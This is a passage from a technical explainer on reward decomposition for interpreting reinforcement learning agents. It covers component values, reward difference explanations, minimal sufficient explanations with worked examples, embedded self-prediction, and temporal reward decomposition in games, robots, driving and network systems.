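*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) applied this procedure to programs that control internet traffic. One program chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a video stream, and its reward combines quality, changes in quality and stalling. Its simulator replays recordings of real network conditions. The program chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another with a similar history. A method that ranks input features by importance listed the same features for both. CrystalBox predicted a stalling penalty for high quality only in the situation where the program chose medium quality.

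CrystalBox reuses the features that the frozen policy has already learned to extract from the state, to reduce the data it needs. It produces an explanation in under 10 milliseconds, while methods that simulate futures on demand took 50 to 250, and its predictions were closer to the outcomes on recordings it hadn't trained on. Patel and colleagues also tried training the policy and the explanation together. Giving the explanation more weight made the policy worse without improving the predictions, perhaps because the values kept changing with the policy. They add that CrystalBox suits tasks with informative rewards at every step. In a maze with a single reward at the end, the recorded sums would vary much more from run to run.

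*TalkToAgent* describes an alternative to learning, which is to run a simulator forward from the current state and add up the component rewards. This doesn't change the agent, but it requires a simulator whenever someone asks a question.

### When the new values don't match the agent's own

Even perfectly accurate component values may not add up to the Q-values the agent compares, because they predict what the policy will collect, while the agent's Q-values also contain any errors from training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experiences. It overestimated the risk of going over 21 if it took another card, so it stopped taking cards too early.

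Suppose a developer froze this agent and then learned separate values for winning and going over 21. These values would show the true risk of drawing another card, and might show that drawing was the better choice. But they wouldn't show that the agent stopped because it overestimated the risk. Component values learned during training, as in drQ, could have shown that mistake.

A mismatch can also arise because the agent learned from clipped or rescaled rewards, or because its Q-values include the effects of exploration. A SAC agent's values include the entropy bonus and tend to be low because SAC takes the minimum of two networks' estimates. If the agent has a critic, a developer can add the gap to the chart as its own bar. For instance, if the critic's value for swerving is 3.0 higher than for the alternative, and the new components add up to a difference of only 1.8, the chart would show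 the remaining 1.2 as "unexplained". Some agents have only an actor, so they have no value estimate to compare with the components' total.

Yau and colleagues also prove that, in general, an agent's Q-values alone are not enough to recover what it expects to happen. For example, if two routes each lead to a reward of 2, a value of 2 at the start is consistent with either route. One workaround is to run the frozen policy and observe which route it takes, but this doesn't reveal what the agent had learned to expect.

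### Robots, cars and networks

Researchers have split critics in many recent systems, mostly to improve training. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, gave a PPO critic one output per reward term and used each output to calculate an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted. When a term such as an energy penalty would push the actor against the robot's main task, their method removes the conflicting part of the push. The method beat PPO by an average of 4.6% on 13 simulated robot tasks, with larger gains where the terms conflicted more.

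Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training*, trained real robot arms with a SAC critic split into a task value and a grasp value. The split and a critic shared between the arm and the gripper together raised the success rate at picking up and placing a banana from 60% to 90%. The grasp value would make a poor explanation, however, because its reward is an exact potential-based shaping term plus a penalty for switching the gripper. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the shaping term adds the same amount to the value of every action in a given state. A difference in grasp value between actions would then come from the switching penalty or from estimation error, not from how good the grasp was.

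*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) describes a legged robot with an arm, trained using separate critics for walking, handling objects and the timing of its steps. Training rescales each critic's advantages to a common range before adding them up. Doubling every walking reward would therefore double the walking critic's values but leave the training signal about the same, so a chart in reward points wouldn't show how the actor learned to balance the three tasks. *GUIDE* (2026) also describes a legged robot trained with several critics, to cope with a mixture of frequent and rare rewards.

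The driving system in *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, has a critic with eight outputs that add up to the total value. One output is for serious events, such as collisions, and another is for reaching a goal. The other six correspond to scores with names like "comfort" and "overspeed". The reward multiplies these six scores together, so it has no separate comfort reward. The designers divide the product among the six outputs according to how far each score falls short of 1.

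This works for training, because the parts still add up to the total, but it would be very misleading in a chart. If all six scores are perfect, each output receives a sixth of the product, or about 0.17 (leaving out a constant factor). If comfort drops to 0.5 and the rest stay perfect, comfort receives the whole product, which is 0.5. The comfort output would therefore be higher for an uncomfortable ride. *DriveZero* describes the split as a way to train the critic and diagnose problems. The system also tests alternative actions by simulating a few steps ahead, which could produce component scores for each action, but it compares only the actions' total scores.

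None of these robot and driving systems uses component values to explain a decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes multiple critics as a way to balance learning objectives.

Communication networks are the exception. Besides CrystalBox, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) compared actions by their component values in agents that adjust virtual reality streams. These agents choose actions by value and have no separate actor. The paper found that the reward for delivering data packets contributed most to good performance, ahead of the rewards for delay and data rate, and used the decomposition to improve how the agents chose actions. *Prioritized Value-Decomposition Network for Explainable AI-Enabled Network Slicing*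 (Salehi, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues, 2025) also has "explainable" in its title, but it splits the value between two agents that share a network, which shows how much each agent contributes and not which rewards favour an action.

### Language model agents

Researchers also use decomposed rewards to train language models that search the web or carry out long tasks. Many of these models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average.

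Adding up the rewards before rescaling them can lose information. Suppose an answer can earn one point for being correct and one for its format. In a group of two attempts, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the total scores are 2 and 0 or 1 and 0. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately before adding them up, so that an attempt that does better on both rewards gets a larger advantage than one that does better on only one. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses this method to train a search agent.

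Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide the reward by skill. Their method, RLDS, has the model grade its own attempt from 1 to 5 on each of a fixed list of subtasks, and name the step that decided each one. It then splits the attempt's reward in proportion to the grades, after subtracting 1 from each. For example, two attempts at a science experiment both earn 0.4:

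| Attempt | Grades: gathering, interpreting | Shares of the reward | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, +0.1 |
| B | 4, 2 | 0.3, 0.1 | +0.1, −0.1 |

GRPO would give both attempts an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. With equal weights, RLDS's advantages also add up to zero for each attempt, but RLDS applies each advantage mainly to the text around its deciding step. Training then encourages B's way of gathering materials and discourages its way of interpreting the results. RLDS scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and 9.8 points higher on a grid navigation task. On two research and question-answering tasks, where the subtask scores varied less, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

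These methods shape what the model learns but don't explain its decisions. An advantage in RLDS compares whole attempts after they end. It doesn't compare the predicted results of two actions, such as searching again and answering now. The shares also come from the model's own grades. Terzolo and colleagues prevent the model from inflating its total reward, but it can still credit the wrong subtask.

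A developer could explain a trained model's decision by treating the model as a frozen policy, forcing each alternative at that decision in turn, letting the model finish the task many times after each one, and averaging each reward component. The task's reward would need components that someone can measure without relying on the model's own grades. For a long research task, each average would require many complete runs.

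## Computing an explanation for one decision

Once an agent has component values that describe its policy, explaining a decision takes little more than subtraction:

1. Choose a state, such as one where the agent did something odd.
2. Choose two actions to compare, usually the one the agent took and one it could have taken instead.
3. Compute every component value for both actions.
4. Subtract the alternative's values from those of the agent's action. The differences form the reward difference explanation (RDX).
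5. If the list is long, reduce it to the few differences that settle the comparison. This is the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX).

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface for computing these explanations. A developer loads a trained agent and a recorded episode, steps through the episode, and picks any two actions to compare. A new comparison needs no further training because the agent already has component values for all its actions.

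### Differences instead of raw values

For each component $c$, the RDX contains the difference

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is an advantage of action $a_1$ and a negative one is a disadvantage. If the component values add up to the Q-values, the differences add up to the agent's overall preference.

A chart of the raw values contains the same information, but it is harder to read. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives these values for two moves in the Atari game Gopher:

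| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Ground is a slight reason not to move left, although it looks like an important reason to do so in the top row, where its value is more than three quarters of the gopher value.

Raw values are less useful when an agent expects to collect most of its future reward whatever it does next. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that for one agent trained on Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. In a bar chart where the best action's bar was 15 centimetres tall, the next would be 0.4 millimetres shorter. That agent didn't split its reward into components, and the differences between components can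 be larger than the gap between totals because they partly cancel when added. But the part of the bars shared by both actions would still take up most of the chart.

Subtraction also hides errors that both actions share. If a network assigns a penalty a value of +5 for both actions, the difference is zero and the RDX does not reveal the error, even though a penalty can never have a positive value. Developers should therefore keep the raw values available.

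### Choosing the alternative

The reasons for an action depend on which alternative it is compared with. Lin and colleagues, whose agents predict features of the future, describe a lander that is falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent prefers to fire the main engine. The prospect of a safe landing is enough to explain why it prefers this to firing the left engine, which would speed up the rotation. It prefers the main engine to doing nothing because of velocity. Its preference for the main engine over the right engine is slight and comes from the distance to the pad and the landing of the right leg.

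Philosophers call an answer to "why this rather than that?" a *contrastive explanation*. Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, apply the idea to choices such as which car to buy. They compare the winner with the runner-up, because close decisions most need explaining. This is a sensible default for an agent too, but a developer who expected a particular action should compare the agent's choice with that action. Comparing it with a terrible alternative gives an easy explanation, but not a very useful one. For example, avoiding a crash explains why a car swerves instead of driving into a wall, but not why it swerves instead of braking.

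A program can sometimes predict which alternative a person has in mind. *Explainable dynamic programming* (Erwig and Kumar, 2021) describes a route planner that adds up distance, traffic and other costs. People may be surprised when the planner doesn't choose the shortest route, so the program finds that route too and compares the two. In the paper's example, the recommended route has a total cost of 30 and the shortest has 31. The shortest route is 3 lower on distance and 2 lower on other costs but 6 higher on traffic, so traffic alone explains the choice. A developer could do the same with an agent by comparing its action with the one that has the highest value for progress.

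### Both halves of the MSX

A chart with a dozen differences is still hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by first adding up all the disadvantages of the preferred action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive half of the MSX is the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

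The negative half explains why the positive half has to be that large. It uses the *just-insufficient advantage*, which is the total of the positive half without its smallest member:

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

The negative half is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

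A greedy algorithm finds both halves:

```
input: Δ[c] for every component c, with a positive total

pros <- components with Δ[c] > 0, largest first
cons <- components with Δ[c] < 0, largest loss first
        (equal sizes go in alphabetical order)
if cons is empty: return {}, {}

d <- total size of all cons
plus <- {}
while total of plus <= d:
    move the next component from pros to plus

v <- total of plus - smallest member of plus
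minus <- {}
while total size of minus <= v and cons is not empty:
    move the next component from cons to minus

return plus, minus
```

Taking the largest advantages first works because no other set of the same size has a higher total. If the three largest advantages don't outweigh $d$, no three advantages do. When several sets of the same size outweigh $d$, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest total, which the greedy algorithm finds automatically. They break remaining ties alphabetically.

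There can be many such ties. With ten advantages of 1 each and a total disadvantage of 4.5, any five advantages are enough, so there are 252 equally good sets. Renaming a component could then change the explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a lorry instead of staying behind it. These are made-up differences in component values between the two actions:

| Goal | Speed | Comfort | Crash | Fuel | Noise | Total |
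|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +4 | +1 | −7 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

1. The disadvantages add up to 7 + 1 + 1 = 9.
2. The largest advantage, goal, is only 6. Adding speed brings the total to 10, which is more than 9, so the positive half is {goal, speed}.
3. Removing speed, the smaller of the two, leaves a just-insufficient advantage of 6.
4. The largest disadvantage, crash, is 7. This is more than 6, so the negative half is {crash}.

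The car overtakes because it predicts more reward for reaching its goal and for speed, and these two advantages together outweigh all the disadvantages. Neither would be enough alone, because overtaking also has a larger predicted crash penalty.

Juozapaitis and colleagues describe an MSX as a certificate for the agent's preference. In the example, the positive half proves that overtaking would still have the higher total without its advantage on comfort. The negative half proves that neither goal nor speed would be enough alone, even if overtaking had no disadvantage on fuel or noise.

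However, the three bars in the MSX are not enough to check the first proof. They show advantages of 10 and a disadvantage of 7, but the hidden disadvantages could add up to more than 3. A chart of an MSX should therefore also show the total disadvantage, which is 9 here. The certificate covers only the agent's predictions, which may be wrong.

If the preferred action is better or equal on every component, there is no trade-off to explain, and Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both halves are empty. However, their formula would return the largest advantage, because an empty set has a total of 0, which isn't greater than a disadvantage of 0. A program therefore has to check for this case first, as the pseudocode above does. It should also display a message such as "better or equal on every component", because a blank chart looks like a fault.

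### A small change can double the explanation

Now suppose that overtaking uses a little more fuel than in the example, and nothing else changes.

| Fuel | Total | Positive half | Just-insufficient advantage | Negative half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | +2.0 | goal, speed | 6 | crash |
| −1.9 | +1.1 | goal, speed | 6 | crash |
| −2.1 | +0.9 | goal, speed, comfort | 10 | crash, fuel, noise |

Between the last two rows, the fuel difference changes by only 0.2 and the car still prefers to overtake, but the MSX grows from three components to all six. The disadvantages now add up to 10.1, more than the 10 points from goal and speed, so the positive half must also include comfort. This raises the just-insufficient advantage to 10, and all three disadvantages are needed to outweigh it.

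At exactly −2, the total disadvantage and the just-insufficient advantage are both 10, so no set of disadvantages is large enough to satisfy the definition. In this case, the pseudocode returns all the disadvantages.

Neural networks can easily make errors of 0.2 on values of this size. Two versions of the same agent could therefore make the same decision with nearly identical RDXs and very different MSXs. A developer who sees an MSX grow or shrink should look at the full RDX before concluding that the agent's reasons have changed. With only six components, it's probably better to show the full RDX instead of the MSX.

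### How short are the explanations?

Erwig and colleagues tested how much an MSX shortens explanations in their fruit game, which has nine reward components. In the state where the four Q-values didn't show why the agent preferred to move right, moving right had disadvantages on four components compared with moving up. These added up to 0.20, and the three largest advantages, all of them for fruits, were enough to outweigh them, with a total of 0.22. Compared with moving left, the advantage for one fruit was enough, at 0.14 against total disadvantages of about 0.12.

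They then counted the reasons needed for every pair of actions under an optimal policy, and in the vast majority of cases one was enough. When one reason is enough, the just-insufficient advantage is zero, so the negative half is the largest disadvantage, if there is one. A typical MSX in this game therefore has one bar in each direction.

This is a good result, but the comparisons include pairs of actions the agent would never choose, many of which are probably easy to tell apart. The margins in the two examples are also only about 0.02, or 1% of the 2 points a fruit earns, so a slightly larger error in one component could add another reason to the explanation.

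Erwig and Kumar found that close decisions need longer explanations. They generated 20,000 random decision problems for each of several settings and found the smallest set of advantages that outweighed the disadvantages. Even when the totals of the two best options were within 1% of each other, these sets left out an average of 55–60% of the components. But the saving was smallest for the closest decisions, which are the ones most in need of explanation. In one real example, a choice between two types of concrete for bridges, the smallest set contained 12 of 18 components. (Grouping the components by stakeholder reduced it to one.)

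The negative half can also be long. In an example from Erwig and Kumar, a program matches people by comparing ten interests. Three advantages are enough to explain why one match is better than another, but showing that two wouldn't have been enough takes all five disadvantages. The full explanation therefore contains eight of the ten interests.

### A short list is not a ranking of causes

Qing et al. (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the RDX for becoming less informative as the number of components grows, and for not identifying the most significant one. They present the MSX as the solution. The MSX helps with the first problem but still doesn't identify the most significant component.

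Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 2, 2 and 2, and one disadvantage of 4. The positive half of the MSX contains only the 5, because that is enough to outweigh the disadvantage. But the other three advantages add up to 6, so the agent would prefer the same action even if the first advantage were zero. An advantage can therefore be in the MSX even though the decision doesn't depend on it. The MSX may also list an advantage of 5.0 and omit one of 4.9, although they matter almost equally.

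A preference depends on an advantage if removing that advantage would reverse the preference or turn it into a tie. This happens only if the advantage is at least as large as the action's total lead. The car's lead is 2, so its decision depends on goal and speed, but not on comfort. In the example with advantages of 5, 2, 2 and 2, the lead is 7, so the decision doesn't depend on any single advantage.

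Even this test covers only the arithmetic of one comparison, so it can't show what the car would do if it were retrained without a reward for speed.

### A stricter standard from planning

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea of a minimal sufficient explanation. It deals with planning, where a program computes the best policy from a complete model of the effects of its actions. Its explanations have to prove that the chosen action is better than every alternative, not just one.

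They divide the value of a policy according to the states that pay each reward. Let $\lambda_i$ be the expected number of visits, after discounting, to the states that pay reward $r_i$. The value of the policy is then the sum of all the terms $\lambda_i r_i$. An explanation $E$ includes some of these terms, and treats every other term as if its states paid the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$:

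$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}$$

The explanation is sufficient if $V_E$ is higher than the Q-value of every other action. To find the smallest sufficient explanation, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* (Khan, Poupart and Black) sorts the terms by *gain*, $\lambda_i(r_i - r_{\min})$, and adds them, largest first, until $V_E$ is high enough.

Both requirements make the explanations longer. Suppose a car swerves instead of braking because swerving is faster, and instead of staying on course because swerving is safer. Each comparison has a one-reason MSX, but an explanation that covers both alternatives needs both reasons. The worst-case assumption can lengthen an explanation just as much. If a robot expects to spend ten steps in states with no penalty, and the worst possible penalty is 5 points per step, leaving those steps out of the explanation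 lowers $V_E$ by 50 points.

Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the worst-case assumption because an agent's preferences come from the disadvantages it actually predicts. This is a good argument when the aim is to explain an agent's choice. The worst-case assumption sets a stricter standard, which is more useful to a designer who wants proof that a planner has chosen the best available action.

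Khan and colleagues still got short explanations. They tested a course adviser for university students in 182 states. Explanations needed one term in 134 of them and two in the rest, out of a maximum of four. For an assistant that helps people with dementia wash their hands, explanations in 382 states needed between two and six of 19 terms. As with the MSX, explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. For the course adviser, the second-best action was worth an average of 46% as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81% when two were needed.

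One of these explanations for recommending a pair of courses was that the student would probably complete all six required courses, with an expected frequency "as high as any other action". This gives the student no reason to choose that pair over another with the same frequency. Thirty-seven students each rated three explanations and reported understanding 59% of them without further information. Many of those who wanted more asked for the frequencies of other actions. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. Most of the other disagreements concerned things the model left out, such as the student's interests.

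The students repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended their system to show the same terms for both options. This gave students the kind of direct comparison an RDX provides.

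## Adding predicted features, timing and subgoals to the explanation

An RDX shows which rewards favour an action, but developers often want to know more. Suppose a lander fires its main engine because it predicts a larger landing bonus. The bar for landing doesn't show whether the engine helps by slowing the fall or by straightening the craft. It also doesn't show when the bonus will arrive, which part of the route the lander is working on, or what in the current state led to the prediction. Researchers have found ways to add each of these to an explanation, but doing so can require more design work or training, or make the explanation harder to read.

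### Predicting features as well as rewards

Lin and colleagues let the agent predict anything a designer can measure. A *feature* is a number that a program computes at every step, such as fuel burned or change in height, and it need not earn any reward. Its *general value function* (GVF) is a Q-value with the feature $f$ in place of the reward:

$$Q_f^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

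A component value is therefore the GVF of a reward component.

If a quantity has a few meaningful ranges, the feature can be 1 inside a range and 0 outside it, so the GVF predicts how long the agent will stay in that range. Otherwise, the feature can be the change since the last step, and the GVF predicts the total future change. Other features are nonzero only at the end of an episode, and their GVFs predict how it will end. For Lunar Lander, this approach produced eight features that closely match the reward components, including one for a safe landing.

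Discounting affects these forecasts too. A lander that brakes now will have a larger velocity forecast than one that brakes just before touchdown, even if both come to rest.

A program could compute such forecasts alongside an ordinary agent, but they might have nothing to do with the agent's choice. In the *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model, the agent has to use them. It calculates each Q-value from the list of predicted features $\hat Q_F$ with a *combining function* $\hat C$, which is a neural network:

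$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

If the features are reward components and the combining function is a sum, this is ordinary reward decomposition. At the other extreme, a designer could use the total reward as the only feature. The agent could still learn, but there would be nothing to explain its choices with.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* describes a simpler design between these two, in which the value of a player's action is a weighted sum of predicted tactical features. An analyst can change the weights afterwards and see how the ranking of actions changes, but the features are still predicted under the old policy.

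### Training an agent to predict itself

ESP training is circular because the predictions describe what will happen if the agent acts greedily, but which action is greedy depends on the predictions. drQ has the same circularity, but it adds its predictions in a fixed sum, whereas an ESP agent also has to learn how to combine its predictions while they are still changing.

The training algorithm, ESP-DQN, stores the features of each step in memory along with the reward. For each stored experience $(s,a,r,F,s')$ it does the following:

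1. Find the action $a^+$ with the highest combined value in $s'$, using the target network.
2. Move the predicted features for $s$ and $a$ toward $F + \gamma\,\hat Q'_F(s',a^+)$.
3. Move the output of the combining function toward $r + \gamma\,\hat Q'(s',a^+)$, without changing the network that predicts the features.

The primes mark values from the target network. All the predictions use the same next action, as in drDQN, so they describe one policy. Step 3 leaves the feature network unchanged because, if errors in the reward could alter it, the "fuel" output might become better at predicting reward but stop measuring fuel.

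The convergence proof for the table version requires the features to carry enough information, a condition Lin and colleagues call *Bellman sufficiency*. Roughly, if the combining function can't distinguish two actions by their predicted features, the actions must have the same true Q-value. Suppose fuel were the lander's only feature. If one action led to a safe landing and another to a crash with the same fuel use, the combining function would have to value them equally. Adding a feature for safe landings would let it distinguish them.

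This condition has to hold for any predictions the agent might make during training, not just the final ones, so a designer would struggle to check it in a large task. The proof also assumes that a small enough change in the predictions doesn't change which entry the agent looks up in its combining table, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

### Splitting a preference that isn't a sum

When an agent adds up its component values, the difference between two actions on each component is that component's contribution to the preference. Contributions are harder to calculate when a neural network combines the features, because a small change in one feature may matter a great deal in some situations and not at all in others. Lin and colleagues solve this with *integrated gradients*, a method other researchers developed to score the inputs of a neural network.

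The method starts at the predictions for the rejected action, $X_b$, and moves in a straight line to the predictions for the preferred action, $X_a$. Along the way it measures how sensitive the combining function is to each feature. The average sensitivity to feature $i$ is its weight:

$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial X_i}\big(X_b + \alpha\,(X_a - X_b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference in the feature, and the contributions add up to the difference in Q-values. In practice, the program averages the sensitivity over 30 points on the line, so the total is approximate.

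This can split values that reward decomposition can't, such as a product of speed and safety. In a made-up example, a racing agent's combining function has learned to multiply the agent's expected distance by its chance of finishing.

| | Distance | Chance of finishing | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Hold the line | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Difference | −2 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.7 | 7 | |
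| Contribution | −1.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |

When two factors are multiplied, the product's sensitivity to one equals the value of the other. Along the line, the chance of finishing rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the average sensitivity to distance is 0.7. Distance falls from 8 to 6, so the average sensitivity to the chance of finishing is 7.

The MSX works as before, with contributions in place of differences. Here the chance of finishing is enough alone, because 2.8 is more than 1.4. (Lin and colleagues use only the positive half.)

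However, the bars are less informative here than when the value is a sum. Going by the bars, holding the line would lead by 1.4 if swerving lost its advantage in the chance of finishing. It would actually lead by 1.0, because 8 × 0.5 is 4 and 6 × 0.5 is 3. The split also depends on the path. Changing the distance first would give contributions of −1.0 for distance and +2.4 for the chance of finishing, while the opposite order would give −1.8 and +3.2. Each pair adds up to 1.4. A straight line is a sensible convention, but a developer shouldn't rely much on the exact length of a bar, and should look at the predicted features as well.

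### Three ESP agents and their flaws

Lin and colleagues tested ESP on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Tug of War is a strategy game the team built in StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that send troops down a top or bottom lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. A player may have thousands of options at each decision, and the only reward is for winning.

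They trained each agent ten times and compared it with a plain DQN and with a DQN that had the same layout as the ESP agent but no training on features. By the end, all the agents did equally well on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. In Tug of War, the ESP agent with 17 features won nearly every game and was more stable than the others. The DQN with the same 17-number bottleneck never learned to play, probably because it had to pass all its information through so few numbers without any guidance on what they should represent.

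The researchers checked the predictions against many simulated runs of each policy. The errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole they rose sharply before falling, because early in training the agent drops the pole at once, which makes its future very predictable.

The Tug of War agent achieved these good results against the opponent it had trained against. Against a new opponent, it lost a game in which it bought only one building to defend its bottom base, although it had enough money to defend it properly. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a better defence from buying more, but that the damage it predicted to the enemy in the top lane outweighed this. It was saving up for an attack. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost this way in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents.

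In Cart Pole, Lin and colleagues took a state in which the cart was close to the right edge and the agent correctly pushed left, then reversed the sign of every number in it. The correct action was now to push right, but the agent pushed left again, toward the left edge. The mistake was obvious without the explanation, which showed that the agent had given more weight to the angle of the pole than to the danger of running out of track. Lin and colleagues suggest more training on the left side of the track, which the agent had presumably seen less often.

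The researchers found no clear flaw in the Lunar Lander agent, although some of its reasons were hard to interpret. In one state just before touchdown, the agent chose to fire an engine rather than do nothing, and they could only guess why the landing feature counted against that choice.

The main drawback of ESP is the work of choosing features and reading the results. A second Tug of War agent had 131 features, including the damage each type of unit would do to every other type. Its explanations were much more detailed, but the researchers needed 11 groups of charts to display one comparison. They also noticed that the agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units. They suggest a network output that can't go below zero, which would remove these impossible values but not necessarily make the predictions accurate.

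### When the rewards will arrive

A component value or a GVF adds up the whole future, so it can't show timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time step instead. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single Q-value with a list of the next $N$ expected rewards, each already discounted, and one last entry for everything after that:

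$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\;\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\;\; \dots,\;\; \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N-1}],\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

The entries add up to the Q-value for the same reason that component values do.

In their example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, one per step, or fly up to a chest worth 4 points that takes as long to reach as the last coin. Both routes earn 4 points, but with a discount factor of 0.95 the coins have the higher Q-value. The last two rows below extend the example with a chest worth 4.327 points, which makes the Q-values equal.

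| Delay in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down: four coins | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up: chest worth 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Up: chest worth 4.327 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Down minus the larger chest | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.71 | 0 |

If coins and chests shared a component called "treasure", an RDX for the last comparison would show no difference. With separate components, it would show a gain of 3.52 on one and a loss of 3.52 on the other, but it still wouldn't show that the reward comes early on one route and late on the other. The timing matters if, for instance, the drone's battery might run out.

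Training relies on a simple shift: a reward that is five steps away from the next state is six steps away from this one. If $q_i$ is the entry for a delay of $i$ steps and $a^+$ is the next action with the highest total, the targets are

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a^+), \qquad y_N = \gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a^+) + q_N(s',a^+)\big]$$

where the middle formula applies to delays from 1 to $N-1$. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, but the entries did not converge to the right values. This makes sense, since many different lists have the same total.

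A long forecast needs many outputs, so a designer can group several steps into one output. Grouping the next 30 steps into fives takes six outputs instead of 30, but makes the forecast less precise about when a reward will come.

The researchers started from DQN agents that could already play Atari games. A new agent with the longer output first learned from the old agent's recorded games while imitating its choices, then practised on its own for 4 million steps. In one run with 25 time steps, the new agents scored slightly higher than the old ones: 399 against 387 on Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 on Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 on Ms. Pac-Man. Training ran only about 10% slower, but the explanations describe the new agent, which may make different decisions from the old one even if it scores as well.

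In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game where the player has to wait between shots. The forecasts for the next two rewards were concentrated at 6 and 15 steps away, while the forecast for the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. Because the agents trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, Towers and colleagues read each forecast as the probability of a reward at that step. The clipping also prevents the chart from showing whether a reward is small or large.

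An example from the submarine game Seaquest shows what timing adds to a comparison of two actions. Firing had an advantage at one time step and a disadvantage of similar size soon afterwards, and then the forecasts for the two actions were the same. The agent apparently predicted that it would fire a moment later if it didn't fire now, so the choice only affected when the reward came. An RDX would have shown a small advantage for firing but not the reason for it.

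The researchers also made separate saliency maps for near and distant rewards. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the predicted reward for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the predicted reward 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks.

Towers and colleagues left combining timing with reward components to future work. *TalkToAgent* combines them, because its simulator can record each reward component at each step. The system follows earlier work that simulated only the most probable future, which can be misleading when chance matters. If an action has a 10% chance of causing a crash, the most likely future contains no crash. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* applies temporal decomposition to GVFs, so the agent can forecast when any chosen outcome will occur. It learns these forecasts both for actions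 the policy would take and for those it would reject. A chart of five components over 40 steps would have 200 numbers for each action, so a developer would need to group the steps or look at one component at a time.

### Which subgoal the agent is pursuing

A correct bar can still be ambiguous if the reader doesn't know where the agent is going. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated robot that had to visit two places, one on its left and one on its right, in either order. An obstacle stood on the way to the left one. The reward had a navigation component, which penalised distance from the places still to visit, and an obstacle component, which penalised getting close to the obstacle.

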